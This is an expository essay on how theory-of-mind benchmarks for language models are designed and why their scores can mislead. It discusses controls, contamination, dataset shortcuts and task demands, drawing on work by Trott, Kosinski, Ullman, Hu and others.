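People who build long lists of tests often hope that the flaws will average out. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the hope in terms of the law of large numbers: many separate measurements of mathematical reasoning should give a better estimate even if each benchmark has problems. Suppose that a model's score on test *i* is

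$$X_i = \theta + b + e_i,$$

where $\theta$ is its ability, $b$ is an error that all the tests share, and $e_i$ is an error peculiar to test *i*. The average over $k$ tests is

$$\bar{X} = \theta + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i.$$

If the separate errors are independent and average zero, the last term shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, but $b$ stays the same size. All of CogToM's items are short written scenes with four options. If a model is good at spotting the kind of option that tends to be correct, all 46 paradigms will overstate its ability, and adding another paradigm in the same format will not help. The formula also assumes that a single ability $\theta$ underlies all the tests, which is far from obvious for theory of mind.

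Variety helps more when the tests have little in common except the ability they are meant to measure. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, borrow this point from the philosopher Marta Halina, who was writing about animals. If an ape reacts the same way to closed eyes, an opaque barrier and a turned head, it is probably responding to what they share, which is that the other animal cannot see. A new kind of test is likewise valuable if a model that passed the others by some trick would probably fail it.

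Hu and colleagues are more sceptical of long lists. They compare cataloguing every behaviour that depends on theory of mind to listing every multiplication problem, and would rather start from a hypothesis about the computation. One of their examples is AGENT, a benchmark of simulated scenes. A model might learn from scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test then shows a figure going through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. The figure is again saving effort, but the scene looks different, so a model that has only learned about bridges should fail. AGENT still measures behaviour, as any test must, but its designers can use the hypothesis to justify including each item.

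CogToM's profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses is therefore more useful than the overall average. Researchers can investigate why GPT-5.1 scored 62% on the see-know task. The model's average of just over 80% is harder to interpret, because nobody has shown that the 46 paradigms belong on one scale or how much weight each should have.

### One story in sixteen versions

After choosing a component and a paradigm, the researcher has to write the items. Trott and colleagues chose beliefs and the unexpected-transfer task, and wrote twelve new stories. In one of them, Sean puts the book he has been reading in a box and takes a sweater from a basket. He goes to the kitchen, and while he is away Anna moves the book to the basket. Sean comes back and wants to read some more. The passage stops mid-sentence at "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the correct next word is "box".

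Each story has sixteen versions, which differ in four ways:

- Knowledge state: in half of the versions, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so the correct word is "basket". A model that always names the original place gets these wrong.
- Knowledge cue: half of the versions end with "Sean thinks the book is in the" and half with "Sean goes to get the book from the". The comparison shows whether the answer depends on having a verb about belief.
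- First mention: the story names the box first in half of the versions and the basket first in the other half, so it does not help to favour whichever place comes first.
- Recent mention: the place that the story names last varies in the same way, so it does not help to favour that one either.

Each of the twelve stories has 16 versions, one for every combination of four two-option features, which makes 192 passages. A model that always picks the place named last is right in exactly half of them, the same as chance. Every passage also names each place twice, so that a model can't gain by favouring the more frequent word. Sean takes a sweater out of the basket, for example, to give the basket its second mention. The stories were new, so GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Trott and colleagues tested, could not have memorised them.

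These controls address shortcuts based on position and frequency, but other shortcuts remain possible. In Sean's story, the phrase "while he is away" appears only when his belief is false. A model that learned to associate such phrases with the original place could get the right answer without tracking anyone's beliefs. Because all sixteen versions share a plot, they also provide less information than sixteen unrelated stories would.

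Putting the scene into words may change the test because, as Hu and colleagues point out, readers usually assume a writer had a reason for including each detail. If a story about a transparent bag of popcorn adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is inside, a reader may take this as a hint, unavailable to someone watching the scene, that Sam will have to rely on the label.

### From two probabilities to a percentage

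The researcher also has to choose an answer format. The benchmarks covered in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* use multiple choice, true-or-false questions, short answers, sentence completion and longer free text. A few have several models work together on a task.

Free-text answers are the closest to ordinary conversation but the hardest to mark. The ConfAIde benchmark, for example, tests whether a model can answer questions without revealing private information. One of its scoring methods searches the answer for a particular person's name. Another has a second model try to recover the private information from the answer. An answer that reveals the information without using the name would pass under the first method and fail under the second.

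Trott and colleagues avoided this difficulty by reading off the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two places. They combined these into a log-odds score:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})} = \ln p(\text{start}) - \ln p(\text{end}),$$

where "start" is the place where the object was first and "end" is the place where it is now. If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" a probability of 0.10, the score is ln 3, or about 1.10. A positive score means that the model favours the original place, a negative score means that it favours the new one, and zero means that it has no preference. The score of 1.10 counts as correct if Sean was in the kitchen when Anna moved the book, and as wrong if he watched her do it.

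The two probabilities in this example add up to 0.40, so the model gives most of its probability to other words. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 would give the same log-odds of 1.10, even though the model would then hardly ever name either place. Trott and colleagues checked whether this mattered by also scoring GPT-3 on its most probable next word, even if that word was neither place. Its accuracy was 73.4% with this method and 74.5% with the log-odds, so the choice made little difference here.

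They also distinguish accuracy from sensitivity. A model is sensitive to the character's knowledge if its log-odds are reliably higher when the belief is false than when it is true. Suppose a model's log-odds average 2.0 on the false-belief passages and 0.5 on the true-belief ones. The difference is in the right direction, so something about Sean's knowledge is affecting the model. But if nearly all of the individual scores are positive, the model gets almost every true-belief passage wrong, and its accuracy is about 50%. GPT-3 was sensitive in this sense, and its accuracy was well above chance.

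For comparison, Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online. Each read one passage, typed the missing word on a new page, and answered two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded anyone who got either question wrong, was not a native English speaker, or typed a word that named neither place. Of the 613 people who remained, 82.7% typed the correct word.

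Before these exclusions the figure was 55.8%, well below GPT-3's. Trott and colleagues had set the exclusion rules in advance, and three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests that many participants were not paying attention. The 82.7% is therefore probably the better estimate of what attentive adults can do, but the finding that people did better than GPT-3 depends on excluding nearly half of the participants.

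### Forty-one models and the word "thinks"

The version of GPT-3 in this study is no longer available, and one model is a small sample. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the same 192 passages. Fourteen were sensitive to the character's knowledge. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance, and the best models reached 74.5%, about the same as GPT-3 and below the 82.7% for people. Larger models tended to be more accurate, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

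These models are small by current standards. The largest in the main sample had about 32 billion parameters, and seven further models, with up to 72 billion, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. The researchers left out the leading commercial models, partly because companies reveal little about how they train them, and acknowledged that those models might do better. The results are useful for studying how the ability varies with size and training, but they don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

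The larger sample also showed an effect of the verb. Both models and people were more likely to choose the original place after "Sean thinks the book is in the" than after "Sean goes to get the book from the". Trott and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People who are sure that the book is in the box tend to say that Sean knows it is there, so "thinks" weakly suggests that Sean may be wrong. A model could learn this association from text. The verb's effect on people was near the middle of the range for the models, but whether the character had seen the move affected people more than it affected any model.

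The verb is a source of construct-irrelevant variance. "Thinks" pushes answers towards the original place, which is correct when the character's belief is false and wrong when it is true. A benchmark that contained only false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would raise models' scores through this effect, and no one could detect it from the scores. Trott and colleagues could detect it because they varied both the verb and the character's knowledge.

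Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested copies of OLMo 2 13B, one of the highest scorers among the 41 models, saved at different points in its training. At the end of the first stage, the model did better than chance on false-belief passages with "thinks" and worse than chance on those without it. Later training improved its answers to false-belief passages without the verb.

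Rivière and colleagues then changed the last sentence to ask about the character who had moved the object. In Sean's story this is Anna, who always knows where the book is because she moved it. When the sentence used "thinks", the model at the end of the first stage favoured the original place for her too. It could usually report where the object started and ended up, and who had moved it. But when asked who had put the object in its original place, it tended to name the wrong character. This is strange, because working out Sean's belief should depend on knowing that he put the book in the box.

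In the test's favor, the model learned most of these basic facts about the story before it learned to answer the false-belief questions, as one would expect if the second ability builds on the first. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to reason about minds. The model could score 74.5% in either case, so the extra questions provided information that the total score could not.

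### Three ways to read a pass

Even a flawless score would leave the claim open. In their original study, Trott and colleagues described three positions that someone might take when a model passes:

- The duck test: if a model behaves as though it attributes beliefs, then it does, and a model with a lower score than people has a less developed form of the same ability.
- Axiomatic rejection: language models cannot attribute beliefs because of what they are, perhaps because they have no body or social life, so a pass shows that the test is flawed.
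- Differential construct validity: the test works for people but not for models, because people and models may reach the same answer in different ways.

The duck test goes naturally with behaviour-matching. Its supporters can point out that psychologists have credited infants and apes with understanding beliefs on similar evidence, and argue that it would be inconsistent to raise the standard only for machines. Axiomatic rejection has the disadvantage that no test result could count against it, as Trott and colleagues note.

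Hu and colleagues support the third position with a thought experiment about the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red mark on an animal's forehead and shows it a mirror. If the animal touches its own forehead, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, but it would be silly to conclude either that the robot recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children. Kosinski's choice between crediting GPT-4 with theory of mind and giving up the classic tasks similarly leaves out the possibility that the tasks are valid for children but not for GPT-4.

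The robot is an easy case because we know how the engineer programmed it. Nobody programmed GPT-3 to solve false-belief stories, so the third position depends on a claim about GPT-3's methods that needs separate evidence. Trott and colleagues do not choose between the three positions. They conclude that exposure to language can produce some sensitivity to what characters know. This is a much weaker claim than saying that GPT-3 has theory of mind, but it is true under all three positions, and it is relevant to the old question of how much children learn about other minds from the way people talk.

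### How most benchmarks compare

Few benchmarks are built with this much care. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six major conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them to the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Then 29 experts recorded how each paper defined the phenomenon it tested, chose its items and scored the answers.

Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. The experts judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that was both explicit and widely accepted. It is acceptable to use a contested definition, such as that of theory of mind, but readers need to know which definition a score depends on. In 12.3% of the papers, the test items came entirely from material that happened to be available. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that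 the benchmark measured what they said it did.

Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a model that scores 76% is better than one that scores 74% or just got luckier with the questions.

These percentages are not very precise. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean that they agreed about 76% of the time. Experts could easily disagree about whether a definition is "contested", so the 47.8% is best read as "roughly half". The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. Even so, its account of common practice would have to be very wrong for the use of statistics to look adequate.

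Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, most of which address a step where theory of mind tests go wrong. Designers should define the ability, say which parts of it they are leaving out, and score its components separately. They should test any other skill the items require, such as producing an answer in a fixed format, so that a failure of that skill is not mistaken for a lack of the ability. They should also sample items from a defined range of tasks, because a score on unrepresentative items may not generalize. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model will handle larger numbers.

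The other recommendations are to explain the limits of any material taken from older tests, check whether the items have leaked into training data, report uncertainty, study the errors, and justify the link between the tasks and the claim. Of these, studying errors is perhaps the most neglected way to check validity. If a model fails false-belief stories because it mixes up the characters, designers can see this in its errors and revise the stories or narrow the claim.

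Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K. They praise its clear task description, varied problems and use of repeated runs, but they would add reworded questions and a set of unpublished problems. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on primary-school mathematics problems. They are less sure about it as a test of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes to the score.

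## Right answers that do not show the ability

Kosinski's study of false-belief stories was more careful than most benchmarks, so it is a good place to look for ways a model could score well without having theory of mind. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) first reported that GPT-4 solved 95% of forty tasks. Kosinski then corrected the tasks on his reviewers' advice, added controls, and republished the study as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), in which GPT-4 scored 75%. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the same questions apply to its successors' scores.

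### Sixteen right answers for one point

Each of the forty tasks consists of eight versions of one story. The character has a false belief in one version and knows the facts in three others, which serve as true-belief controls. The remaining four versions reverse these, for example by putting chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn" instead of popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate". After each version, the model gets two separate prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. It solves the task only if all sixteen answers are right.

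A model that picked at random between two possible answers each time would have a $(1/2)^{16}$ chance of solving a task, or 1 in 65,536. A model that always got the facts right and guessed only about beliefs would solve one task in $2^8 = 256$, or about one for every six times it took the whole 40-task test. GPT-4 solved 30 of the 40 tasks, so it was not guessing.

The other ten models did much worse. GPT-1, GPT-2 and the small versions of GPT-3 solved none of the tasks, while davinci-003, a large version from late 2022, solved 20%. The comparison with six-year-olds uses figures from a meta-analysis of 178 studies. It is rough, but it doesn't obviously favor GPT-4, because the children had to get fewer versions right to earn a point.

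### What true-belief controls can catch

A model can beat chance without understanding anything if it has a habit that fits the items. In a standard unexpected-transfer story, the right answer is always the object's original location, so a model that always names that location scores 100% on a test made up only of such stories. If the test adds an equal number of controls in which the character watches the move, the model gets all the controls wrong, because the right answer is now the new location, and its score drops to 50%. If a fraction $q$ of the stories involve a false belief, the model scores $q$, so a test with four false-belief stories for every control would still give it 80%.

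It helps to pair each false-belief story with its control and give credit only when the model gets both right, as Kosinski does on a larger scale.

| What the model does | False-belief stories | True-belief controls | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the first place | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always names the current place | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses between the two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
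| Names the first place if the story contains "while he is away", and otherwise the current place | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model in the bottom row gets a perfect score by looking for a phrase. Controls detect a shortcut like this only if it no longer leads to the right answer on them, so the designer has to think of the shortcut first.

Researchers have seen habits like these in real models. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) found that GPT-3 answered at most 60% of belief questions correctly after seeing a few worked examples. Its accuracy on true-belief questions peaked at four examples, apparently because it was defaulting to the object's most recent location. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, LLaMA2, a model family from Meta, beat people at detecting faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. The speaker in a faux pas is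 always ignorant of something, so a model that is too ready to call people ignorant will do well. When the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to have known, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory.

Kosinski cites the effect of his controls on older models. Davinci-003 solved 60% of the tasks when only the false-belief stories and their reversals counted, and 20% when the controls counted too. The scoring rule alone would produce a similar fall, so the fall does not by itself show that the controls exposed a habit. A task has four prompts without the controls and sixteen with them. If davinci-003 made slips independently and equally often on every prompt, and got all four right 60% of the time, it would get all sixteen right $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$ of the time. To tell a habit from slips, one has to look at which answers were wrong, because errors from a habit would be concentrated in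 the controls, while slips would be spread across all the versions.

Kosinski also reports a correlation of 0.98 between unexpected-contents and unexpected-transfer scores across the eleven models, and suggests that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, drives both. That factor could also be general skill with language.

### The dilemma and its missing premise

In 2023 Kosinski presented readers with a dilemma, which goes roughly like this:

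1. The false-belief tasks are valid tests of theory of mind in people.
2. GPT-4 passes them.
3. If a test is valid, then whatever passes it has the ability.
4. So GPT-4 has theory of mind. Anyone who denies this has to give up the first premise, and with it decades of research on children.

If a machine can pass theory of mind tests without having theory of mind, Kosinski asks, "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?"

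Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, disputed the second premise for GPT-3.5, which failed when he made small changes to the stories. He expected later models to pass, but thought the dilemma would fail even then because of the third premise.

Kosinski never states the third premise, and the robot programmed to pass the mirror test is a counterexample to it. We can assume that nobody has programmed children to respond to red dots, but a simple control would show that the robot is only responding to red, because it would also touch its forehead when shown a tomato.

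Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a test's validity depends on assumptions about who is taking it. A psychologist who gives a child the Sally-Anne story assumes a good deal about how children arrive at answers, and those assumptions may not hold for a language model.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{ability} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{no ability} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{ability})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no ability})} \times \frac{P(\text{ability})}{P(\text{no ability})}.$$

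Suppose that 90% of children who understand false beliefs pass the test, as do 10% of those who do not. A pass then multiplies the odds that a child understands false beliefs by nine. Now suppose that a model with theory of mind would pass 90% of the time, but a model without it would pass just as often because it has read so many similar stories. A pass would then leave the odds that a model has theory of mind unchanged, even if the test stories were identical to the children's.

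### What else is there besides behaviour?

Kosinski has a good reply, a version of the duck test. In 1983, psychologists credited children with understanding Maxi's belief because of what they said and where they pointed, without looking inside their heads. Kosinski also quotes Alan Turing's remark that instead of arguing over whether others think, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

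Ullman answers that people do care about the process behind behaviour when they know something about it. We can fairly ignore a recording of "have a nice day" set off by a motion detector, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same thing. He adds that children get far less input than language models and that we have reason to think the two are structured differently.

Millière and Buckner say that we have independent reasons to attribute theory of mind to people, because it emerges early, applies specifically to agents, and can vary separately from general intelligence. Kosinski could reply that most of this evidence is behavioural too. That seems right, so a sceptic should not rule out behavioural evidence for machines in principle. But the evidence about people comes from many kinds of behaviour over many years, and forty short stories are a small part of what one would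 want for a model.

Kosinski also responds to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows written instructions for answering messages in Chinese. The answers are fluent, but the person understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand it either. Kosinski thinks this is true of a single neuron but misleading about a network. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator follows instructions for doing that neuron's job. He argues that this replica would understand Chinese, though none of the operators would. The replica could be built up gradually from a single room, so he reasons that theory of mind must appear somewhere along the way.

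This is a reasonable argument against the view that no machine could have theory of mind. It does not show whether GPT-4 has it, and Kosinski leaves that question to the reader. By 2024 he also accepted that memory and unnoticed language patterns probably explain some of the right answers. The remaining disagreement is about how many they explain, which depends on the particular ways a model could pass without the ability.

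### Stories the model has already read

In *How Not to Test GPT-3*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected to Kosinski's first results because GPT-3 could have learned about the tasks from its training text. The two papers behind the tasks, including Wimmer and Perner's, have more than 11,000 citations, and at least seven English Wikipedia articles discuss the experiments. GPT-3 could describe the experiments when asked. Psychologists who give these tasks to three-year-olds can be fairly sure that the children have not read about them.

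Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. To guard against this, Kosinski had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write new stories. A model that had memorised the Smarties story word for word would get little help from it on a new story about a bag of popcorn. But the model might have learned the plots of the classic stories, which stay the same when the names and objects change.

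Kosinski responds that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a remembered plot to the controls and the reversed stories. This claim is too strong. Simple recitation would fail on them, but a model that had also learned which phrases go with which ending might pass.

He also responds that exposure is not in itself an objection. He expects models to acquire theory of mind by reading about people with false beliefs, and children seem to learn partly from stories too. This is fair, since a child who learns multiplication at school can really multiply. But to show the ability, the learning must carry over to situations unlike the lessons.

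There are several ways to check for contamination, and none of them is very good for false-belief stories:

- Researchers can search the training data for strings of words from the test. Millière and Buckner note that a simple paraphrase escapes this, and outsiders usually cannot search a commercial model's training data anyway.
- They can compare problems that were in the training data with problems that were not. GPT-4 did much worse on problems from the programming contest Codeforces that it had not seen. However, a false-belief story written yesterday can still have a plot from 1983.
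- They can scramble the words. Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 10,000 shuffled versions of a story, followed by three intact prompts. It gave the right set of answers for 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled stories about a cat in a basket, when guessing would give 12.5%. So it was not just reacting to which words occurred. But shuffling destroys the plot as well, and a model that had memorised the plot would do equally badly.

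In their letter replying to Kosinski, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for tasks with radically different patterns, "not just novel particulars". Because scores jumped so suddenly, they suspect that developers may have explicitly trained newer models on false-belief tasks. If so, a model should attribute false beliefs to characters who have none whenever a story follows the familiar pattern.

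Marcus and Davis describe a more decisive experiment: retraining GPT-3 on text that never mentions the false-belief experiments and seeing whether it still passes. They do not expect anyone to do it. Even if someone did, the training text would presumably still include many novels in which a character comes home too late to know what has happened.

Contamination probably does not explain all of the models' right answers. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 benchmark that Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. Models still beat chance on it, and larger models did better, though GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

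### Failures that disappear after publication

Ullman apologises to future researchers in a footnote because publishing his altered stories makes them available as training data. Hu and colleagues call the resulting problem "training away". A developer trains a model on the cases it got wrong, and the model then gets them right without any change in its basic method, like the multiplication program whose owner keeps adding products to its table. A commercial model could fail a story in March and pass it in June under the same name.

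Writing new stories solves this problem only for a while, because any story researchers send to a company's model could become training data. Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models instead, because nobody can update a downloaded copy without the researcher's knowledge. But the copy still retains what it learned before its release. The training data of a model built in 2026 may well include Ullman's 2023 paper, so the model's success on his stories is weaker evidence of theory of mind than the same success would have been in 2023.

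People can also misjudge progress by retesting only the failures, because such a test can detect improvement but not decline. In 2020 Marcus and Davis published six of GPT-3's blunders, with a link to all the examples they had tried. Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander tried the six on a newer version, got four reasonable answers, and concluded that it had improved markedly. Marcus and Davis then reran the whole list, and the share of clearly right answers had risen only from 45% to 50%. The newer version also failed some questions that the older one had answered correctly. Asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

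A better method is to write a large set of similar stories, publish half of them, and test later models on both halves. If scores rise from 40% to 90% on the published half but only from 40% to 55% on the unpublished half, about 15 points of the gain apply to stories of this kind in general, and the other 35 appear to come from publication. The comparison works only while the unpublished half stays secret, which is hard to guarantee if the researchers run it on a company's servers. It also cannot detect training on the plot the stories share, since this would raise both scores.

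### Datasets that a few rules can solve

A model that lacks the ability being tested can still answer items it has never seen if the items themselves reveal the answers. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and Grant (2018) used a program to generate false-belief stories from templates, as a dataset for the neural networks of the time. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019) then solved the whole dataset with a handful of rules that ignore the characters.

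In a story of this style, Isla and Benjamin might enter a bathroom where the cabbage is in the green pantry. Benjamin exits, and Isla moves the cabbage to the red drawer. The question is where Benjamin will look for it. The rule for such questions checks whether "exited" appears after the sentence that first places the cabbage. If it does, the answer is the last place mentioned for the cabbage before the final "exited". If not, the answer is its last place in the story. Here the rule correctly gives the green pantry. It would wrongly give the same answer for Isla, who moved the cabbage herself, but the templates never include that question.

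Accidental regularities like this are called dataset artefacts, and a model that exploits one is using a shortcut. Le and colleagues built a new dataset, ToMi, to remove them. A single random generator produces all the types of story, so that "exited" no longer reveals the type. It adds irrelevant characters and remarks, shuffles the order of comings and goings, and varies whose belief the question is about. Le and colleagues also ask six questions about every story and count the story as correct only if all six answers are right:

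$$\text{Acc}_J = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \prod_{q \in Q_s} \mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_q = a_q).$$

Here $S$ is the set of stories, $Q_s$ is the set of questions about story $s$, and the last term is 1 if the model's answer $\hat{a}_q$ matches the correct answer $a_q$ and 0 otherwise. One wrong answer makes the product zero.

On ToMi, the old rules still got 77.5% of the answers right, but only 36.5% of the stories. The best of the three networks got 90.6% of the answers and 66.8% of the stories right. On questions about where a character would look, its accuracy was 94% when the character's belief was true and only 55% when it was false. Its overall accuracy on answers was high largely because the test included many easy questions about the facts.

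Randomising the stories also caused problems. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) notes that ToMi does not always make clear which room a container is in, so a reader who reasonably assumes that the pantry is in the kitchen can be marked wrong. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in four of the eight theory-of-mind datasets they audited, including ToMi.

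They show a language model a small sample of items and ask it to propose rules that might predict the correct answers, such as "choose the longest option". They then test each rule on other items and accept it as a plausible shortcut if it beats the better of two baselines, guessing and always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. If there are four options and each is correct equally often, a rule needs at least 45% accuracy. They also measure how much information surface features, such as the words an option shares with the story, give about whether the option is correct.

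The worst case was Hi-ToM, a dataset of nested questions such as where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are. A model that Zhong and colleagues had trained on the dataset did better on questions with three or four people (over 95%) than on those with one or two (89.5%), although each extra person should make a question harder. This happened because nearly all the questions can be answered by finding where the object was when the first person named in the question (Nathan, in this example) left. This rule alone scores 95% overall and 99% on the longest questions.

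Zhong and colleagues also trained small models on ExploreToM, another dataset with shortcuts. One model's score on it rose from 49.5% to 96.4%, while its score on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to 32.5%. They conclude that the model had learned shortcuts instead of theory of mind. These results show that a high score on one set of stories does not necessarily carry over to others. The fall on Hi-ToM is harder to interpret, because Hi-ToM has the worst shortcuts of all, and the model may have learned shortcuts that don't work on it.

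This kind of audit can only find rules that a person or a language model can put into words, so it may miss a regularity that a neural network has picked up but nobody would think to describe. Finding a shortcut also does not prove that a given model uses it. On the four flawed datasets, the shortcuts scored over ten points higher than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with no special training on those datasets. If GPT-4o had been relying on those rules throughout, it would have scored higher.

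### Forks belong in kitchens

Hu and colleagues describe a story in which Anne puts her fork in the kitchen and leaves, and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might give the right answer, that Anne will look in the kitchen, just because people keep forks there. That knowledge comes from the model's training, so the problem is not an artefact of the dataset.

Reversing the places controls for general knowledge. If Anne leaves her fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, Anne believes it is in the bedroom, while general knowledge suggests the kitchen. A model that relies on general knowledge gets only one of the two stories right, so it scores 50% on average and zero if both have to be right. Kosinski's reversed versions provide this control.

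Another control is to measure the model's probabilities without the story. Suppose that after "Anne will look for her fork in the", with nothing before it, a model gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.60 and "bedroom" 0.02. The log-odds are $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$ in favour of the kitchen. If they are still 3.4 after the full story, the story has made no difference, but the model would still be marked correct. If they rise to 5, something in the story has raised the odds of "kitchen". The cause could be Anne's belief, or only that the story mentions the kitchen first, so this control does not replace the others.

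Reversed stories can be odd, and oddity makes a test harder for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. People also use general knowledge to work out what others think. If nobody has told us where Anne left her fork, "the kitchen" is a sensible guess about where she thinks it is. A designer can avoid these problems by using containers that suit the object equally well, such as a box and a basket. But the Sally-Anne story uses those same containers, and it probably appears many times in the model's training data.

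## Wrong answers that do not show a lack of the ability

A low score can mislead as badly as a high one. Most adults cannot work out 213 × 261 in their heads but can do it on paper, so they fail because they cannot hold the intermediate results in memory, not because they cannot multiply. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. An auxiliary demand is anything a test item requires besides the ability it is supposed to test, such as remembering a long story or answering in a fixed format. When a test-taker cannot meet such a demand, their performance falls short of their competence.

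Psychologists have argued for decades about whether children who fail false-belief tests lack the ability to understand beliefs. They once broadly agreed that children pass these tests from about the age of four. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk et al., 2023) recounts that sceptics then objected that the tests also require language skills and self-control. Other researchers designed simpler tests that recorded only where infants looked, and 15-month-olds seemed to pass them. Some psychologists concluded that babies can already attribute beliefs and that three-year-olds fail Maxi's story because they cannot yet express what they understand. Critics replied that the infants' looking might have a simpler cause, in which case removing the language demands had also removed the need to understand beliefs.

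### Do demands hold weaker models back more?

If task demands mask abilities in young children, they might also do so in small language models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested this idea on four abilities, none of which was theory of mind. For each ability, it compared a more demanding test method with a less demanding one.

| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
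|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | The model writes the answer | Researchers compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Solving a problem with a tempting wrong answer | The model writes the answer | Researchers compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | A prompt asks which word is likely to come next | Researchers read off the word's probability directly |
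| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | A prompt asks which of two sentences is better | Researchers compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

Hu and Frank ran these tests on thirteen open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They call the advantage of the less demanding method the demand gap. Where the scores are accuracies, it is a difference in log-odds:

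$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}},$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ is accuracy with the less demanding method and $p_{\text{high}}$ is accuracy with the more demanding one. If a small model scores 60% and 20%, the gap is about 1.79. If a large model scores 90% and 80%, the gap is 0.81.

The gap tended to be smaller in larger models, though this trend was not statistically significant for the problems with tempting answers. Hu and Frank also tracked two of the abilities during the training of one model, OLMo 7B. The gap narrowed for both as training went on, so the less demanding method revealed them earlier.

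Guessing could explain part of the gap between picking an answer from a list and writing one. A model with no ability will sometimes pick the right answer by luck but will almost never write it by luck. Such a model would show a gap, which would shrink as the model learned. The word and grammar tasks are better evidence of hidden ability, because guessing gives 50% under both grammar methods and the word task has no list to guess from.

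Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a demand is informal. They would say that bigger numbers make an arithmetic item harder, while turning it into a word problem adds a demand. But bigger numbers also put more strain on memory, so it isn't always clear how to separate the ability from the demands. The dispute about false-belief stories involves the same uncertainty.

### The transparent bag of popcorn

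In February 2023, Ullman altered stories that GPT-3.5 had passed in Kosinski's study. In the original, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In one altered version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as what Sam believes is inside. The probability was 98% in a version where Sam cannot read, and 87% in one where she filled the bag and wrote the label herself.

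Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a much larger number of successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261, he would conclude that it has not learned a general method, rather than give it 99% for multiplication. This argument is good if the harder item requires only more of the same ability, but weaker if the item also requires something else, as 213 × 261 does, which is why people who can multiply often get it wrong too.

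Another of Ullman's results suggests that GPT-3.5's answers to the transparent-bag story were unstable. When asked what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag, the model favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported the opposite because an accidental double space in his prompt made "chocolate" the likelier answer.

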